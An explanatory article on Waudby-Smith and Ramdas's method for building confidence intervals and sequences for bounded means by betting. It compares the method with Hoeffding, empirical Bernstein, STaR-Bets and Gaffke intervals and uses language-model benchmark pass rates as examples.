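# Waudby-Smith and Ramdas on estimating bounded means by betting

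## Bounding an unknown average when only its range is known

Many quantities are averages of something with a known range. A language model's pass rate on coding problems is the average of scores that are each 0 or 1, and marks out of ten fall between 0 and 1 after division by ten. An evaluator who grades a few hundred answers sees only the average of that sample, which may differ from the true average over all the questions the sample came from. Statisticians call this true average a bounded mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, gave a method for enclosing it in an interval. An imaginary gambler bets against each value the average might have, and the method excludes a value once the wealth of the gambler betting against it is large enough.

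The textbook interval is the sample average plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many observations roughly follows a bell curve, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept this method for language-model benchmarks with thousands of examples, but found that on small specialised benchmarks it usually gives error bars that are far too short. If a model passes all 30 of its test questions, the sample variance is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero length at 100%.

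The guarantee that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas want holds at every sample size and for every distribution on the range. Write X₁, X₂, … for the observations, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and μ for the true mean. They assume only that each observation has expected value μ given the earlier ones. Independent draws from one pool satisfy this, and so do draws whose spread or shape changes over time while the mean stays put. (Drawing from a finite list without repeats does not quite satisfy it, and they treat that case separately.)

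A confidence interval at level 1 − α is a range computed from a fixed number n of observations whose probability of containing μ, called its coverage, is at least 1 − α. Coverage describes the procedure, not any single result. With α = 0.05, an evaluator who repeated the procedure many times would miss the true mean in at most about one repetition in twenty. A confidence sequence gives a range after every observation, and with probability at least 1 − α all of those ranges contain μ at once. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build a confidence sequence for a new model's capability on a fixed question set and choose which questions to ask so that the ranges shrink as fast as possible.

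### Two standard intervals

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known interval of this kind in 1963. With X̄ for the sample mean and ln for the natural logarithm, it is

X̄ ± √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

At α = 0.05, Hoeffding's interval has a half-width of 0.136 for 100 observations and 0.043 for 1,000. The width depends only on n and α, so an evaluator can calculate it before grading anything, but it also means the interval is no narrower when the scores barely vary. The interval has to be wide enough for the largest possible variance of scores between 0 and 1, which is 1/4 and occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

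Knowing the standard deviation σ can make the interval much shorter than Hoeffding's. Maurer and Pontil (2009) point out in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* that Bennett's inequality, which uses σ, would give an interval about 2σ times as long in large samples. For fair coin flips, σ is 1/2, so knowing it doesn't shorten the interval. One example in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's slides has a variance of about 0.0046, so σ is about 0.07 and the interval would be about a seventh as long as Hoeffding's.

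Evaluators rarely know σ. Maurer and Pontil replace it with an estimate from the data, and intervals built this way go by the name of empirical Bernstein bounds. Their theorem limits the error on one side only. For a two-sided interval each side takes half of α, which gives

X̄ ± [ √( 2V ln(4/α) / n ) + 7 ln(4/α) / (3(n − 1)) ]

where V is the sample variance. The first term is the price of ordinary sampling noise, and it shrinks with the spread of the scores. The second has no V in it. Its factor of 7/3 is a sum of two charges, and the proof shows where they come from. Bennett's inequality carries a correction of 1/3 even when the variance is known, because a bounded quantity can still produce rare large deviations that a small variance does not exclude. The other 2 is for having estimated the standard deviation: the true one may exceed the sample one by up to √( 2 ln(4/α) / (n − 1) ), and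 multiplying that allowance into the first term leaves a remainder of this size.

The second term shrinks like 1/n, faster than the first, so it hardly matters in very large samples but dominates in small ones. With 100 observations and α = 0.05, it is 0.103 whatever the data look like. That is already about three quarters of Hoeffding's 0.136, before adding the first term, which accounts for sampling noise.

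A smaller loss persists however large the sample. Maurer and Pontil need two statements to hold together, one about the mean and one about the variance, and they allot half the permitted error to each. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) reports that this even split makes a one-sided 95% interval about 11% longer in large samples. The same calculation gives 9% for a two-sided interval.

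### What an early look does

Both formulas assume that the analyst fixed n in advance and looked at the data only once. Grünwald (2023), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Waudy-Smith and Ramdas*, describes a company's data science team that wants to rule out, with α = 0.001, a mean below some value μ₀. The team plans to check after 5,000 outcomes whether the lower end of its interval is above μ₀. At 1,000 outcomes, an impatient boss asks whether the evidence is already strong enough. The team checks, finds a significant result and stops.

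This breaks the guarantee because the team has two chances to be wrong. Each look can go wrong with probability up to 0.001, so the probability that at least one goes wrong can be up to 0.002. Grünwald makes the less familiar point that the coverage would also have been lost if the look at 1,000 had shown nothing and the team had carried on to 5,000 as planned.

The team lost its coverage guarantee by being ready to stop at 1,000, even though it carried on. Coverage depends on all the data sets the team might have seen, and on some of those it would have stopped there with a false result. The guarantee would have held if the team had committed in advance to ignore whatever it saw.

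A team that knows it will look exactly twice can give each look half of α. Unplanned looks are harder to allow for. If an analyst computes Hoeffding's interval after every observation and never stops, the interval is certain to miss the true mean at some point, as long as the scores vary at all. This happens because the interval's width shrinks at the rate 1/√n, while the sample mean's largest deviations from the true mean shrink slightly more slowly.

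A confidence sequence fixes this because, with probability at least 1 − α, all its ranges contain μ simultaneously. The analyst may therefore stop at any moment, for any reason found in the data so far, and the range at that moment still contains μ with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call a method with this property anytime-valid. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) developed such sequences for a wide class of problems in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*.

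### A fair game and Ville's inequality

A gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 can bet against a candidate mean m, say 0.5. Before each observation X, the gambler may buy tickets that cost 1 each and pay X/m. If the true mean is m, a ticket pays back its price on average, so the game is fair. If the true mean is higher, a ticket pays back more than its price on average. A gambler who suspects a lower mean can buy the opposite ticket, which pays (1 − X)/(1 − m). *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (Hendriks, 2018) describes the bet as a lottery of this sort.

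The first kind of ticket never pays a negative amount because X is never below 0, and the second never does because X is never above 1. A gambler who stakes no more than their current wealth therefore cannot fall into debt. The stake may depend on everything seen so far but not on the coming observation. Probabilists call such a stake predictable.

With m = 0.5 and pass/fail scores, the first ticket pays 2 for a pass and nothing for a fail. A gambler who always stakes a fifth of their wealth multiplies it by 1.2 with each pass and by 0.8 with each fail. If the model passes 80% of the time, the gambler's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 30 questions. If it passes half the time, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit.

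The gambler's wealth in a fair game is a test martingale, meaning a process that starts at 1, never goes negative, and has an expected next value, given everything so far, equal to its present value. If the expected next value is at most the present value, the process is a test supermartingale, and the game is fair or tilted against the player.

Jean Ville proved the fact on which the whole method depends. The probability that a test martingale or supermartingale *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, then, a gambler in a fair game has at most one chance in twenty of ever turning 1 into 20, however long the game lasts and however clever the stakes. The reason takes a few lines, and Hendriks gives the argument in general form:

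- Let the gambler quit on first reaching 20. Quitting cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so expected wealth after any given number of rounds is still 1.
- Let p be the probability of having reached 20 by then. Wealth is at least 20 in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so expected wealth is at least 20p.
- Hence 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 1/20. The number of rounds played no part in this, so the limit holds however long the game goes on.

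No tighter bound holds in general. A gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin reaches 16 after four straight wins, which has probability exactly 1/16.

To build a confidence sequence, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run one game for every candidate mean from 0 to 1, all on the same observations. After each observation, they keep the candidates whose gambler still has less than 1/α. Although this involves infinitely many tests, only the game against the true mean can cause an error, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of that error over all times at once. In the other games, the faster the gambler's wealth grows, the sooner false candidates drop out and the shorter the remaining range becomes.

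Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recover Hoeffding's interval from the same scheme, using a game in which each observation multiplies the gambler's wealth by exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8), where λ is a fixed number that sets the size of the bet. When m is the true mean, this factor averages at most 1, and less than 1 for most distributions, so the wealth is a supermartingale and the game usually favors the house. Ville's inequality still holds, but wealth grows more slowly than it could, so the interval keeps more false candidates for the mean than it needs to. The paper's central step is to make the game fair, so that the factor averages exactly 1 when m is the true mean.

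### The paper and its predecessors

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas released the preprint in October 2020 and were still revising it in August 2022. Carnegie Mellon University lists Waudby-Smith as a doctoral student in statistics. Ramdas held posts there in statistics and machine learning, and has since moved to Stanford University as an associate professor of statistics. The Royal Statistical Society discussed the paper at an online meeting on 23 May 2023 and published it in 2024 in its journal, *Series B* (volume 86, issue 1), with sixteen contributions from discussants and a reply. *Anthony C Davison and Igor Rodionov's contribution to the Discussion* calls the problem a "statistical hardy perennial". Grünwald, who opened the discussion, said that such a large improvement on a decades-old problem is rare, and that the gain appears even when nobody intends to look at the data early.

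The method builds on much older work. Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis introduced his inequality and put martingales and their betting interpretation at the centre of probability theory. Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s also rest on a martingale, though he did not present them that way. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) names Herbert Robbins, Donald Darling, David Siegmund and Tze Leung Lai as the pioneers of confidence sequences, in work from 1967 to 1976. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability on games in two books, published in 2001 and 2019, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas take their language from those books. Their mathematics extends the work of Howard and colleagues, who used exponential supermartingales, which correspond to bets with a house edge.

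Two predecessors came even closer. Hendriks independently developed the same kind of wealth process for bounded data and posted it in a January 2018 preprint. It was intended for financial audits, in which an auditor checks randomly chosen items until the evidence rules out a material misstatement. In a 2021 rewrite, Hendriks says that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use the same technique, and traces it further back to Philip Stark and an idea of Harold Kaplan's. Stark had used Kaplan's martingale to audit elections, where officials draw ballots without replacement, but it becomes computationally demanding as the sample grows.

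Waudby-Smith and Ramdas test every candidate mean with a martingale, and they acknowledge that "at a high level, this approach is not new". They mainly contribute bets that adapt to the data, differ from one candidate mean to the next and still take little computation, and a single construction that covers fixed samples, continuous monitoring and sampling without replacement.

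## How to compute the interval by betting

To use the betting method, an analyst needs the scores, the range they can fall in, and a rule for placing bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas then build the interval in five steps:

1. Scale the data. If a score Y can fall anywhere from a to b, use X = (Y − a)/(b − a), which runs from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a fine grid of candidate means m, and start a separate game against each one with a wealth of 1.
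3. Before each observation, set a predictable bet λ in every game, between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m.
4. When the observation X arrives, multiply the wealth in each game by 1 + λ(X − m).
5. Keep every m whose wealth is still below 1/α, and convert the lowest and highest back to the original scale.

After t observations, the wealth in the game against m is

Kₜ(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m))

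A positive λ is a bet that the true mean is above m, and a negative λ is a bet that it is below. When λ is positive, the gambler risks a share λm of their wealth, so the gambler who staked a fifth of their wealth against m = 0.5 was using λ = 0.4. The limits on λ keep the gambler out of debt. Since X − m is never below −m, a gambler who sets λ = 1/m can lose all their wealth but no more.

The game against the true mean μ is fair because λ is already settled when X arrives, and X has expected value μ given the past:

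E[Kₜ(μ) | past] = Kₜ₋₁(μ) × (1 + λₜ(E[Xₜ | past] − μ))

= Kₜ₋₁(μ) × (1 + 0) = Kₜ₋₁(μ)

The wealth against μ is therefore a test martingale whatever rule sets the bets, and Ville's inequality applies to it.

By Proposition 2 of the paper, every test martingale for this problem has the form above, for some predictable λ. At each step, a test martingale multiplies wealth by 1 + f(X), where f(X) must average zero under every distribution with mean μ. Some of those distributions have only two possible values, one on each side of μ. For f(X) to average zero under such a distribution, the line joining its two points on the graph of f must equal zero at μ. This holds for every such pair only if f is itself a straight line that equals zero at μ, so f(X) = λ(X − μ).

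Conversely, if the wealth is a strictly positive martingale for even one constant nonzero bet, then each observation has expected value μ given the earlier ones, so the method makes no unnecessary assumptions. Getting a shorter interval from a test martingale requires better bets. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) likewise treats the choice of bets as the key influence on the interval's performance, in theory and in practice.

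### Choosing the bets

A gambler may always bet zero, but then their wealth stays at 1 and the interval never shrinks. Suppose a model passes 80% of the time and the gambler bets against m = 0.5. Raising the stake from 20% to 60% of their wealth cuts the typical number of questions needed to reach a wealth of 20 from about 30 to about 16. A stake of 95% is too large, because each failure leaves them with only 5% of their wealth. They then lose money in the long run, even though they are right that the model passes more than half the time.

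The gambler doesn't know at the outset whether the true mean is above or below m. In the hedged interval, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend, the gambler splits the starting stake between an account that bets only upward and one that bets only downward. With an equal split, the interval excludes m when either account reaches 1/α. At α = 0.05, that account has to grow fortyfold, from 0.5 to 20.

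The sum of the two accounts is a test martingale, and the larger account never exceeds that sum, so the guarantee holds when the larger account is compared with 1/α. Comparing the sum instead would exclude slightly more candidates, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the difference negligible. Using the larger account also ensures that the remaining candidates always form an interval.

For a sample of fixed size n, both accounts use bets of size

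λₜ = √( 2 ln(2/α) / (n σ̂²ₜ₋₁) )

where σ̂²ₜ₋₁ is the variance estimated from the observations before the t-th. The formula comes from an approximation. For small bets, the logarithm of 1 + λ(X − m) is about λ(X − m) − λ²(X − m)²/2. Adding this up over n observations, and asking when the total reaches ln(2/α), shows that the interval extends below the sample mean by about

ln(2/α)/(nλ) + λσ²/2

As the bet size λ increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The recommended λ minimizes their sum. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, that λ is about 0.17 for fair coin flips and about 0.86 for scores with a standard deviation of 0.1.

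The estimates of the mean and variance are

μ̂ₜ = (1/2 + X₁ + … + Xₜ)/(t + 1)

σ̂²ₜ = (1/4 + (X₁ − μ̂₁)² + … + (Xₜ − μ̂ₜ)²)/(t + 1)

The extra 1/2 and 1/4 supply a starting value before any data arrive. They also keep the variance estimate above zero when the early scores are all the same. If the approximation or the estimate is poor, the interval gets longer but keeps its coverage.

If the sample size n is not planned in advance, the analyst replaces n in the formula for λ with t ln(t + 1). The bets then shrink as data accumulate, at a rate that makes the interval's half-width fall roughly like √(ln t / t).

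If every interval in a confidence sequence contains μ, so does their intersection. The analyst can therefore permanently exclude a candidate the first time its wealth reaches 1/α, even if the wealth later falls. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend this running intersection for fixed samples too, since it can't lengthen the interval.

In small samples the formula often gives a larger bet than the gambler can afford. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore cap the upward bet at c/m and the downward bet at c/(1 − m), where c is the largest share of an account that one observation can wipe out. They suggest setting c to 1/2 or 3/4. In the example of the model that passes 80% of the time, the gambler still needs about 16 questions when c is 1/2.

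### Betting for the fastest growth

The variance formula doesn't look at how far m is from the data. A different approach goes back to John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs and argued in 1956 that a gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. For even odds and a known pass rate of 80%, his rule gives the stake of three fifths used above. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt it to an unknown distribution under the name GRAPA (growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative). Before each observation, GRAPA picks the constant λ that would have made the most money against m on the data so far. This means solving

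Σ (Xᵢ − m)/(1 + λ(Xᵢ − m)) = 0

over the earlier observations, and solving it again for every candidate at every step. A cheaper version, aGRAPA, replaces 1/(1 + y) with 1 − y, which gives an explicit answer:

λₜ = (μ̂ₜ₋₁ − m) / (σ̂²ₜ₋₁ + (μ̂ₜ₋₁ − m)²)

The analyst truncates the bet to lie between −c/(1 − m) and c/m. The data determine the bet's sign, so the analyst doesn't need to split the stake between positive and negative bets. A low estimated variance makes the bet larger in magnitude.

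Waudby-Smith and Ramdas timed several rules on a laptop with a four-core processor, using 1,000 simulated coin flips and, for the rules that need a grid, 1,000 candidate means:

| Rule | How it bets | Always gives an interval? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConBo with LBOW | Bets only against the two current ends of the interval, using a simple lower bound on wealth | Yes | 0.08 |
| Hedged | Uses the variance formula in two accounts | Yes | 0.25 |
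| aGRAPA | Uses the explicit approximation to GRAPA | No | 0.35 |
| hgKelly | Averages 20 constant bets in each direction | Yes | 1.38 |
| ONS-m | Adjusts λ after each observation by a rule from online learning | No | 12.45 |
| Kelly (apparently GRAPA) | Solves for the fastest growth at every step | No | 197.38 |

The hedged rule's speed and its guaranteed interval make it a sensible default.

Howard, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas publish code for these methods in a free library called confseq. On its project page, *Confidence sequences and uniform boundaries*, they describe it as early-stage and not stable, so an analyst should record the version used. The betting functions exist only in Python. The library also has a function that is easy to call by mistake, bernoulli_confidence_interval, which accepts any data between 0 and 1 but uses an older supermartingale that doesn't adapt to the variance.

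### Ten passes in ten trials

Suppose a model passes all ten of its test questions, and the evaluator uses the hedged interval with α = 0.05 and an equal split. The formula asks for a bet of at least 1.7 each time. That is more than the cap allows for every candidate near the lower limit, so the cap alone decides the bets. (The version without a planned n gives the same result here.)

Each pass multiplies the upward account by 1 + c(1 − m)/m, which is 1.5 when m = 0.5 and c = 1/2. The account has grown 38.4-fold after nine passes and 57.7-fold after ten. Excluding 0.5 requires 40-fold growth, so the tenth pass removes it from the interval.

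The lower limit is the m for which ten passes multiply the account by exactly 40. It works out as c/(c + 0.446):

| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Hedged, c = 1/2 | 0.528 |
| Hoeffding | 0.571 |
| Hedged, c = 3/4 | 0.627 |
| Hedged, c = 1 | 0.692 |

The upper limit is 1 in every case. With the more cautious of the two suggested caps, the betting interval is longer than Hoeffding's on these data.

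With c = 1, the lower limit equals that of the exact binomial interval for pass/fail data, but the bet behind it is reckless. A gambler who stakes everything on a pass loses the whole account if the result is a failure, and no later run of passes can restore it. With c = 3/4, a failure leaves a quarter of the account, and with c = 1/2, it leaves half. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require c below 1 for the hedged interval.

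### Drawing from a finite list

An evaluator often draws questions from a fixed list without repeating any. The list's average stays the same, but the expected score of the next draw depends on the earlier ones. If the early draws contain a larger share of passes than the full list, the remaining questions contain a smaller share. Betting against a constant m would then no longer be fair, even when m is the true mean.

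To make it fair again, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace m at each step with the mean that the unseen items would need if m were the average of the whole list of N:

mₜ = (Nm − sum of the scores so far) / (number of items left)

The rest of the procedure is the same, except that mₜ replaces m in the wealth formula, the limits on λ and the caps. Suppose a list has 100 questions, the first ten drawn are all passes, and m = 0.5. The full list would then contain 50 passes, so 40 of the remaining 90 questions must be passes, and mₜ is 40/90, or about 0.44. Because this is lower than 0.5, another pass is less expected and increases the wealth more.

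Even in this short run, the gain is enough to exclude 0.5 at the ninth pass instead of the tenth, with c = 1/2 and an equal split. Some candidates can be excluded without betting. After ten passes, for example, an average below 0.10 is impossible because the unseen questions would need a negative total. The program should exclude any candidate whose mₜ falls below 0 or above 1.

### Errors and how they show

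Several likely errors make the interval shorter, so the output looks better than it should. The worst is choosing a bet using the observation it is placed on, for example because the program computes the variance from the full sample or has an off-by-one indexing error. In an extreme case, a gambler who sees each fair coin flip before choosing a side can multiply their wealth by 1.5 on every flip. Their wealth passes 20 on the eighth flip, which excludes the true mean of 0.5.

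The analyst can check for errors in the computation by simulating many data sets with a known mean and counting how often the interval misses it, which should be at most a fraction α of the time. The average wealth from betting against the true mean should also be close to 1. It's best to check that average after only a few observations, because in long games a few very large winnings dominate it.

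Negative wealth sometimes reveals that the range is wrong. For example, the wealth turns negative if a score of 1.2 appears when the gambler has bet downward against m = 0.9 with c = 1/2. An analyst who scales by the largest value in the sample gets no such warning. Suppose one answer in 500 takes an hour, while the rest average five seconds and never exceed ten. The true mean is about 12 seconds. A sample of 100 answers will contain no slow one about 82% of the time, and the analyst will then report an interval that ends below ten seconds.

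The range has to come from knowledge of how the scores arise. Davison and Rodionov say this requirement looks highly restrictive. They add that the method may have much wider uses, because the paper's Proposition 3 extends the same form of wealth process to unbounded quantities.

Choosing the betting rule after seeing the results also breaks the guarantee. An evaluator who sees ten passes and then chooses c = 1 has used those outcomes to set the bets. A reader can't detect this from the output, and can only check whether the evaluator wrote down the rule, the cap and the split beforehand.

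An evaluator who can't decide between rules can divide the stake among them, since an average of test martingales is also a test martingale. In the ten-pass example, dividing each account equally among caps of 1/2, 3/4 and 1 gives a lower limit of 0.647. A failure would then wipe out only the part capped at c = 1.

A coarse grid can cut off the ends of the interval. In the ten-pass example with c = 1/2, a grid in steps of 0.1 keeps 0.6 and drops 0.5, but the true lower limit is 0.528. Reporting 0.6 would wrongly exclude the values between 0.528 and 0.6. Reporting the next grid point outward, here 0.5, is safe, and a root-finding routine can locate the limit itself. If the method rejects every grid point, the interval may be so short that it falls between them. If a fine grid is also empty, either this is one of the rare samples in which the method rejects the true mean, or an assumption is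 wrong, such as the assumption that the mean is constant.

Both remedies rely on the surviving candidates forming an interval, which aGRAPA doesn't guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct a counterexample from two scores of 0 and an unusually small starting variance of 1/20. The three wealth values they print, at candidates 0.03, 0.08 and 0.4, don't show a gap among the surviving candidates. Their formula does produce one at a threshold of 6 (α = 1/6), where it excludes candidates from about 0.77 to 0.93 and keeps those from about 0.93 to 1. They had to search for such a case and say that gaps are uncommon in practice. An analyst using aGRAPA should still scan the whole grid and report the range from the lowest surviving candidate to the highest.

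The interval also depends on the order of the data. Suppose the model passes ten of eleven questions, and the evaluator uses c = 1/2 with the running intersection. If the failure comes last, 0.5 drops out of the interval at the tenth pass and stays out. If the failure comes first, the upward account against 0.5 reaches only 14.4, and 0.5 stays in. An analyst who tries several orders and reports the shortest interval is again choosing the bets after seeing the data.

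For a fixed sample of independent observations, the analyst can remove most of this dependence by shuffling the data many times, computing the final wealth for each shuffle and averaging the results. At the true mean, each shuffle's final wealth has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the average. Markov's inequality, the counterpart of Ville's for a single point in time, then implies that the average has at most an α chance of reaching 1/α.

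The analyst can't use the running intersection when averaging wealth over shuffles. Halfway through, different shuffles have used different observations, so no gambler who sees the data one at a time could have the averaged wealth. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't apply to its path, and the guarantee holds only for the final value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried this averaging on their empirical Bernstein interval and found that it neither helped nor hurt.

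## How tight the betting intervals are

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use scores from a Beta(10, 30) distribution as one of their examples. These scores cluster around 0.25, with a standard deviation σ of about 0.068. For 1,000 of them and α = 0.05, the formulas give these half-widths:

| Interval | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.043 |
| Maurer–Pontil empirical Bernstein | 0.017 |
| Large-sample limit of the hedged interval, σ√(2 ln(2/α)/n) | 0.0058 |
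| Normal approximation, 1.96σ/√n | 0.0042 |

Hoeffding's interval is 7.4 times as long as the hedged limit because it allows for a standard deviation of 1/2, which is 7.4 times the real one. Maurer and Pontil's interval adapts to the variance, but 0.010 of its 0.017 comes from a term that doesn't depend on the data. With this variance, that term stays larger than the variance term until n is about 2,600. The hedged interval avoids most of this extra width because the gambler uses the variance estimate only to size the bets, so the interval needs no separate allowance for error in the estimate.

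The hedged limit is still 39% longer than the normal approximation, so an analyst needs nearly twice as many observations to get the same precision. The excess falls to 26% at α = 0.01 and 18% at α = 0.001. This gap exists because the inequality behind the guarantee is exact only for a gambler who finishes with nothing or exactly the target, while a gambler who stakes a steady fraction usually finishes between the two or far above the target.

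In large samples, an interval based only on the final wealth misses the true mean about 0.7% of the time, although the guarantee allows 5%. Taking the running intersection shortens the interval and raises the miss rate to about 3%.

### Simulations and proofs

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found in simulations that betting intervals were much shorter overall than those from other methods, most visibly when the variance was low. They simulated four kinds of data, pass/fail or continuous with high or low variance, and sampled with and without replacement. They compared the betting intervals with Hoeffding's interval, empirical Bernstein intervals and the supermartingale methods of Howard and colleagues, among others. For sampling without replacement, they added bounds by Serfling and by Bardenet and Maillard, and their own earlier method. Each curve averages only five draws, which is enough to show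 a large gap but not to rank two methods that nearly tie.

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) presents a competing interval that did very well on the Beta(10, 30) data. It builds on a 1969 interval by Anderson that is never longer than Hoeffding's. The competing interval took over 11 minutes to compute at n = 300, whereas the hedged interval takes a fraction of a second.

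A short argument proves that some bets never do worse than Hoeffding's. In Hoeffding's game, an observation X multiplies wealth by exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8). As a function of X, this factor curves upward, so between X = 0 and X = 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at those two points. Hoeffding's lemma implies that the line's height at X = m is at most 1. Raising the line until its height there is exactly 1 gives 1 + b(X − m), an ordinary bet of size b. This bet multiplies wealth by at least as much as Hoeffding's game on every observation, so its interval is never longer.

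Waudby-Smith and Ramdas state their version of this result for n of at least 40 ln(2/α), about 148 at α = 0.05. The straight-line argument holds for any n, but only for those particular bets. The recommended hedged bets can do worse in small samples, as they did after ten passes with c = 1/2. The paper's proof that betting intervals shrink at the rate 1/√n also doesn't cover them.

Shekhar and Ramdas supplied more of the missing theory in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*. They multiply each interval's width by √n and compare the limits for independent draws from one distribution. With suitably chosen bets, the order from shortest to longest is:

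1. the betting interval, which is at least as short as the next two
2. Bernstein's interval, which requires the true variance, tied with a closed-form empirical Bernstein interval from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's paper
3. Maurer and Pontil's interval
4. Hoeffding's interval

The order of the last two intervals reverses when the variance is close to its maximum. At α = 0.05, Maurer and Pontil's interval is shorter than Hoeffding's only if the standard deviation σ is below 0.458. For pass/fail scores, this means a pass rate below about 30% or above about 70%.

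Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove a limit on how short any valid interval can be. For a candidate mean m above the true mean, the limit depends on which distribution is hardest to tell apart from the true one, among all distributions on the same range with mean at least m. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the average evidence per observation that separates the two, and its smallest value over these distributions is the information projection. If n times this value is less than about ln(1/α), no method can reliably exclude m after n observations without breaking its guarantee for some other distribution.

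The betting interval matches this limit except for a factor of 2 in the width and an extra term, proportional to ln n, in the evidence required. The extra term can matter in practice. At n = 1,000, ln n is 6.9, while ln(1/α) is only 3.0 at α = 0.05. The lower limit is also loose. For the Beta(10, 30) example, it is a half-width of about 0.0025, well below even the normal approximation's 0.0042. A noticeably shorter interval is therefore possible even though the betting interval is "near-optimal", and several papers have since found one.

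### Adjusting the bets to the time left

Voráček and Orabona (2025) argue in *STaR-Bets* that earlier betting methods were designed for continuous monitoring and waste money when n is fixed. A gambler who has reached the target should stop, but a fixed rule may keep betting and lose the winnings. If the gambler is far from the target with few rounds left, they should bet heavily, because finishing with a little money is no better than finishing with none. The running intersection already solves the problem of betting past the target, but a gambler who is behind near the end may still bet too little.

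Their remedy is to recompute the bet before each observation. If T = 2/α is the target, K the current wealth, r the number of observations left and v̂ the estimated variance, the bet is

λ = √( 2 ln(T/K) / (r v̂) )

subject to the usual cap. At the start this equals the hedged bet. Applied to Hoeffding's game, the same idea gives an interval that is never longer than Hoeffding's and is sometimes shorter. Voráček and Orabona also report that STaR-Bets consistently beats the interval of Phan and colleagues.

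The width of the STaR-Bets interval is provably optimal up to a factor of 1 + o(1), which approaches 1 as n grows. This optimality is relative to the variance-adaptive rate √(σ² ln(1/α)/n), not the normal approximation. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, found in simulations that the STaR-Bets width settles above the normal one. They attribute the gap to samples whose running total crosses a boundary early and then falls back. The gambler wins on these samples, which uses up some of the error allowance, but the best test for a fixed n would not reject on them.

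Voráček and Orabona also question the common practice of designing bets to minimize regret, the gap in log wealth between the gambler and the best constant bet chosen in hindsight. Minimizing regret works very well for confidence sequences, but at a fixed n even the optimal regret-minimizing strategy introduces an extra logarithmic term.

### Gaffke's interval

Norbert Gaffke proposed a construction in 2005 that doesn't involve betting. For the lower limit, it adds a score of 0 to the sample and averages the n + 1 values with random weights that sum to 1, with every division of the weight equally likely. The lower limit is the value that this random average falls below with probability α/2. For the upper limit, it adds a score of 1 instead and takes the value that the average exceeds with probability α/2.

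With pass/fail scores, Gaffke's interval is the same as the exact binomial interval. For other scores, its coverage was only a conjecture for two decades, until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026 for independent observations. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) then showed that, for independent draws from one distribution, its width approaches that of the normal approximation.

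Their simulations also compared it with an interval by Austern and Mackey that has the same large-sample limit. These are half-widths for n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, next to the values from the formulas:

| Scores | Hedged limit | Austern–Mackey | Gaffke | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 10% pass rate | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
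| Uniform | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Beta(2, 5) | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The simulated values are averages over 1,000 samples, or 250 for Beta(2, 5). The Austern–Mackey figures were computed on a coarse grid, which tends to overstate the width. In one check at n = 500, the grid added about 0.009 to the half-width, so it may account for much of the difference in width from Gaffke's interval. In a separate comparison on five distributions, including Beta(10, 30), Gaffke's interval was shorter than the STaR-Bets and Waudby-Smith–Ramdas intervals at every sample size, but the results were averaged over only five repetitions.

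"Inadmissible" in the title means that another valid method gives intervals that are never longer and sometimes shorter. Ming and colleagues construct such improvements, but with three or more observations the improvements apply only when all but two of the scores exactly equal the candidate mean, so they do not yet provide a better interval for general use.

Independence is a more serious restriction. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas point out that Gaffke's interval is not valid under the betting method's weaker assumption, that each observation has the same mean given the earlier ones. Two observations are enough to show this. Suppose the true mean is 0.025, and the first observation is 0.51 with probability 4.9% and 0 otherwise. If the first is 0.51, the second is exactly 0.025. If the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 2.5% and 0 otherwise.

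Each score then has mean 0.025 given any earlier score. Gaffke's one-sided 95% lower limit exceeds this mean when the scores are 0.51 and 0.025, or 0 and 1. Together these cases have probability 7.3%, more than the permitted 5%. The second score varies only if the first has not already produced an error, which creates a second chance of error.

Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study an assumption between these two, in which each observation has the right mean given all the others, including later ones. The example breaks this assumption, because the first score must have been 0.51 if the second is 0.025. They prove that, under this assumption, an analyst testing one side can choose the most profitable constant bet after seeing the data and still exclude m when the wealth reaches 1/α. Wang and Zhao conjectured this for independent data in 2003. The result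 doesn't cover other choices made after seeing the data, such as picking among adaptive rules or reordering the observations.

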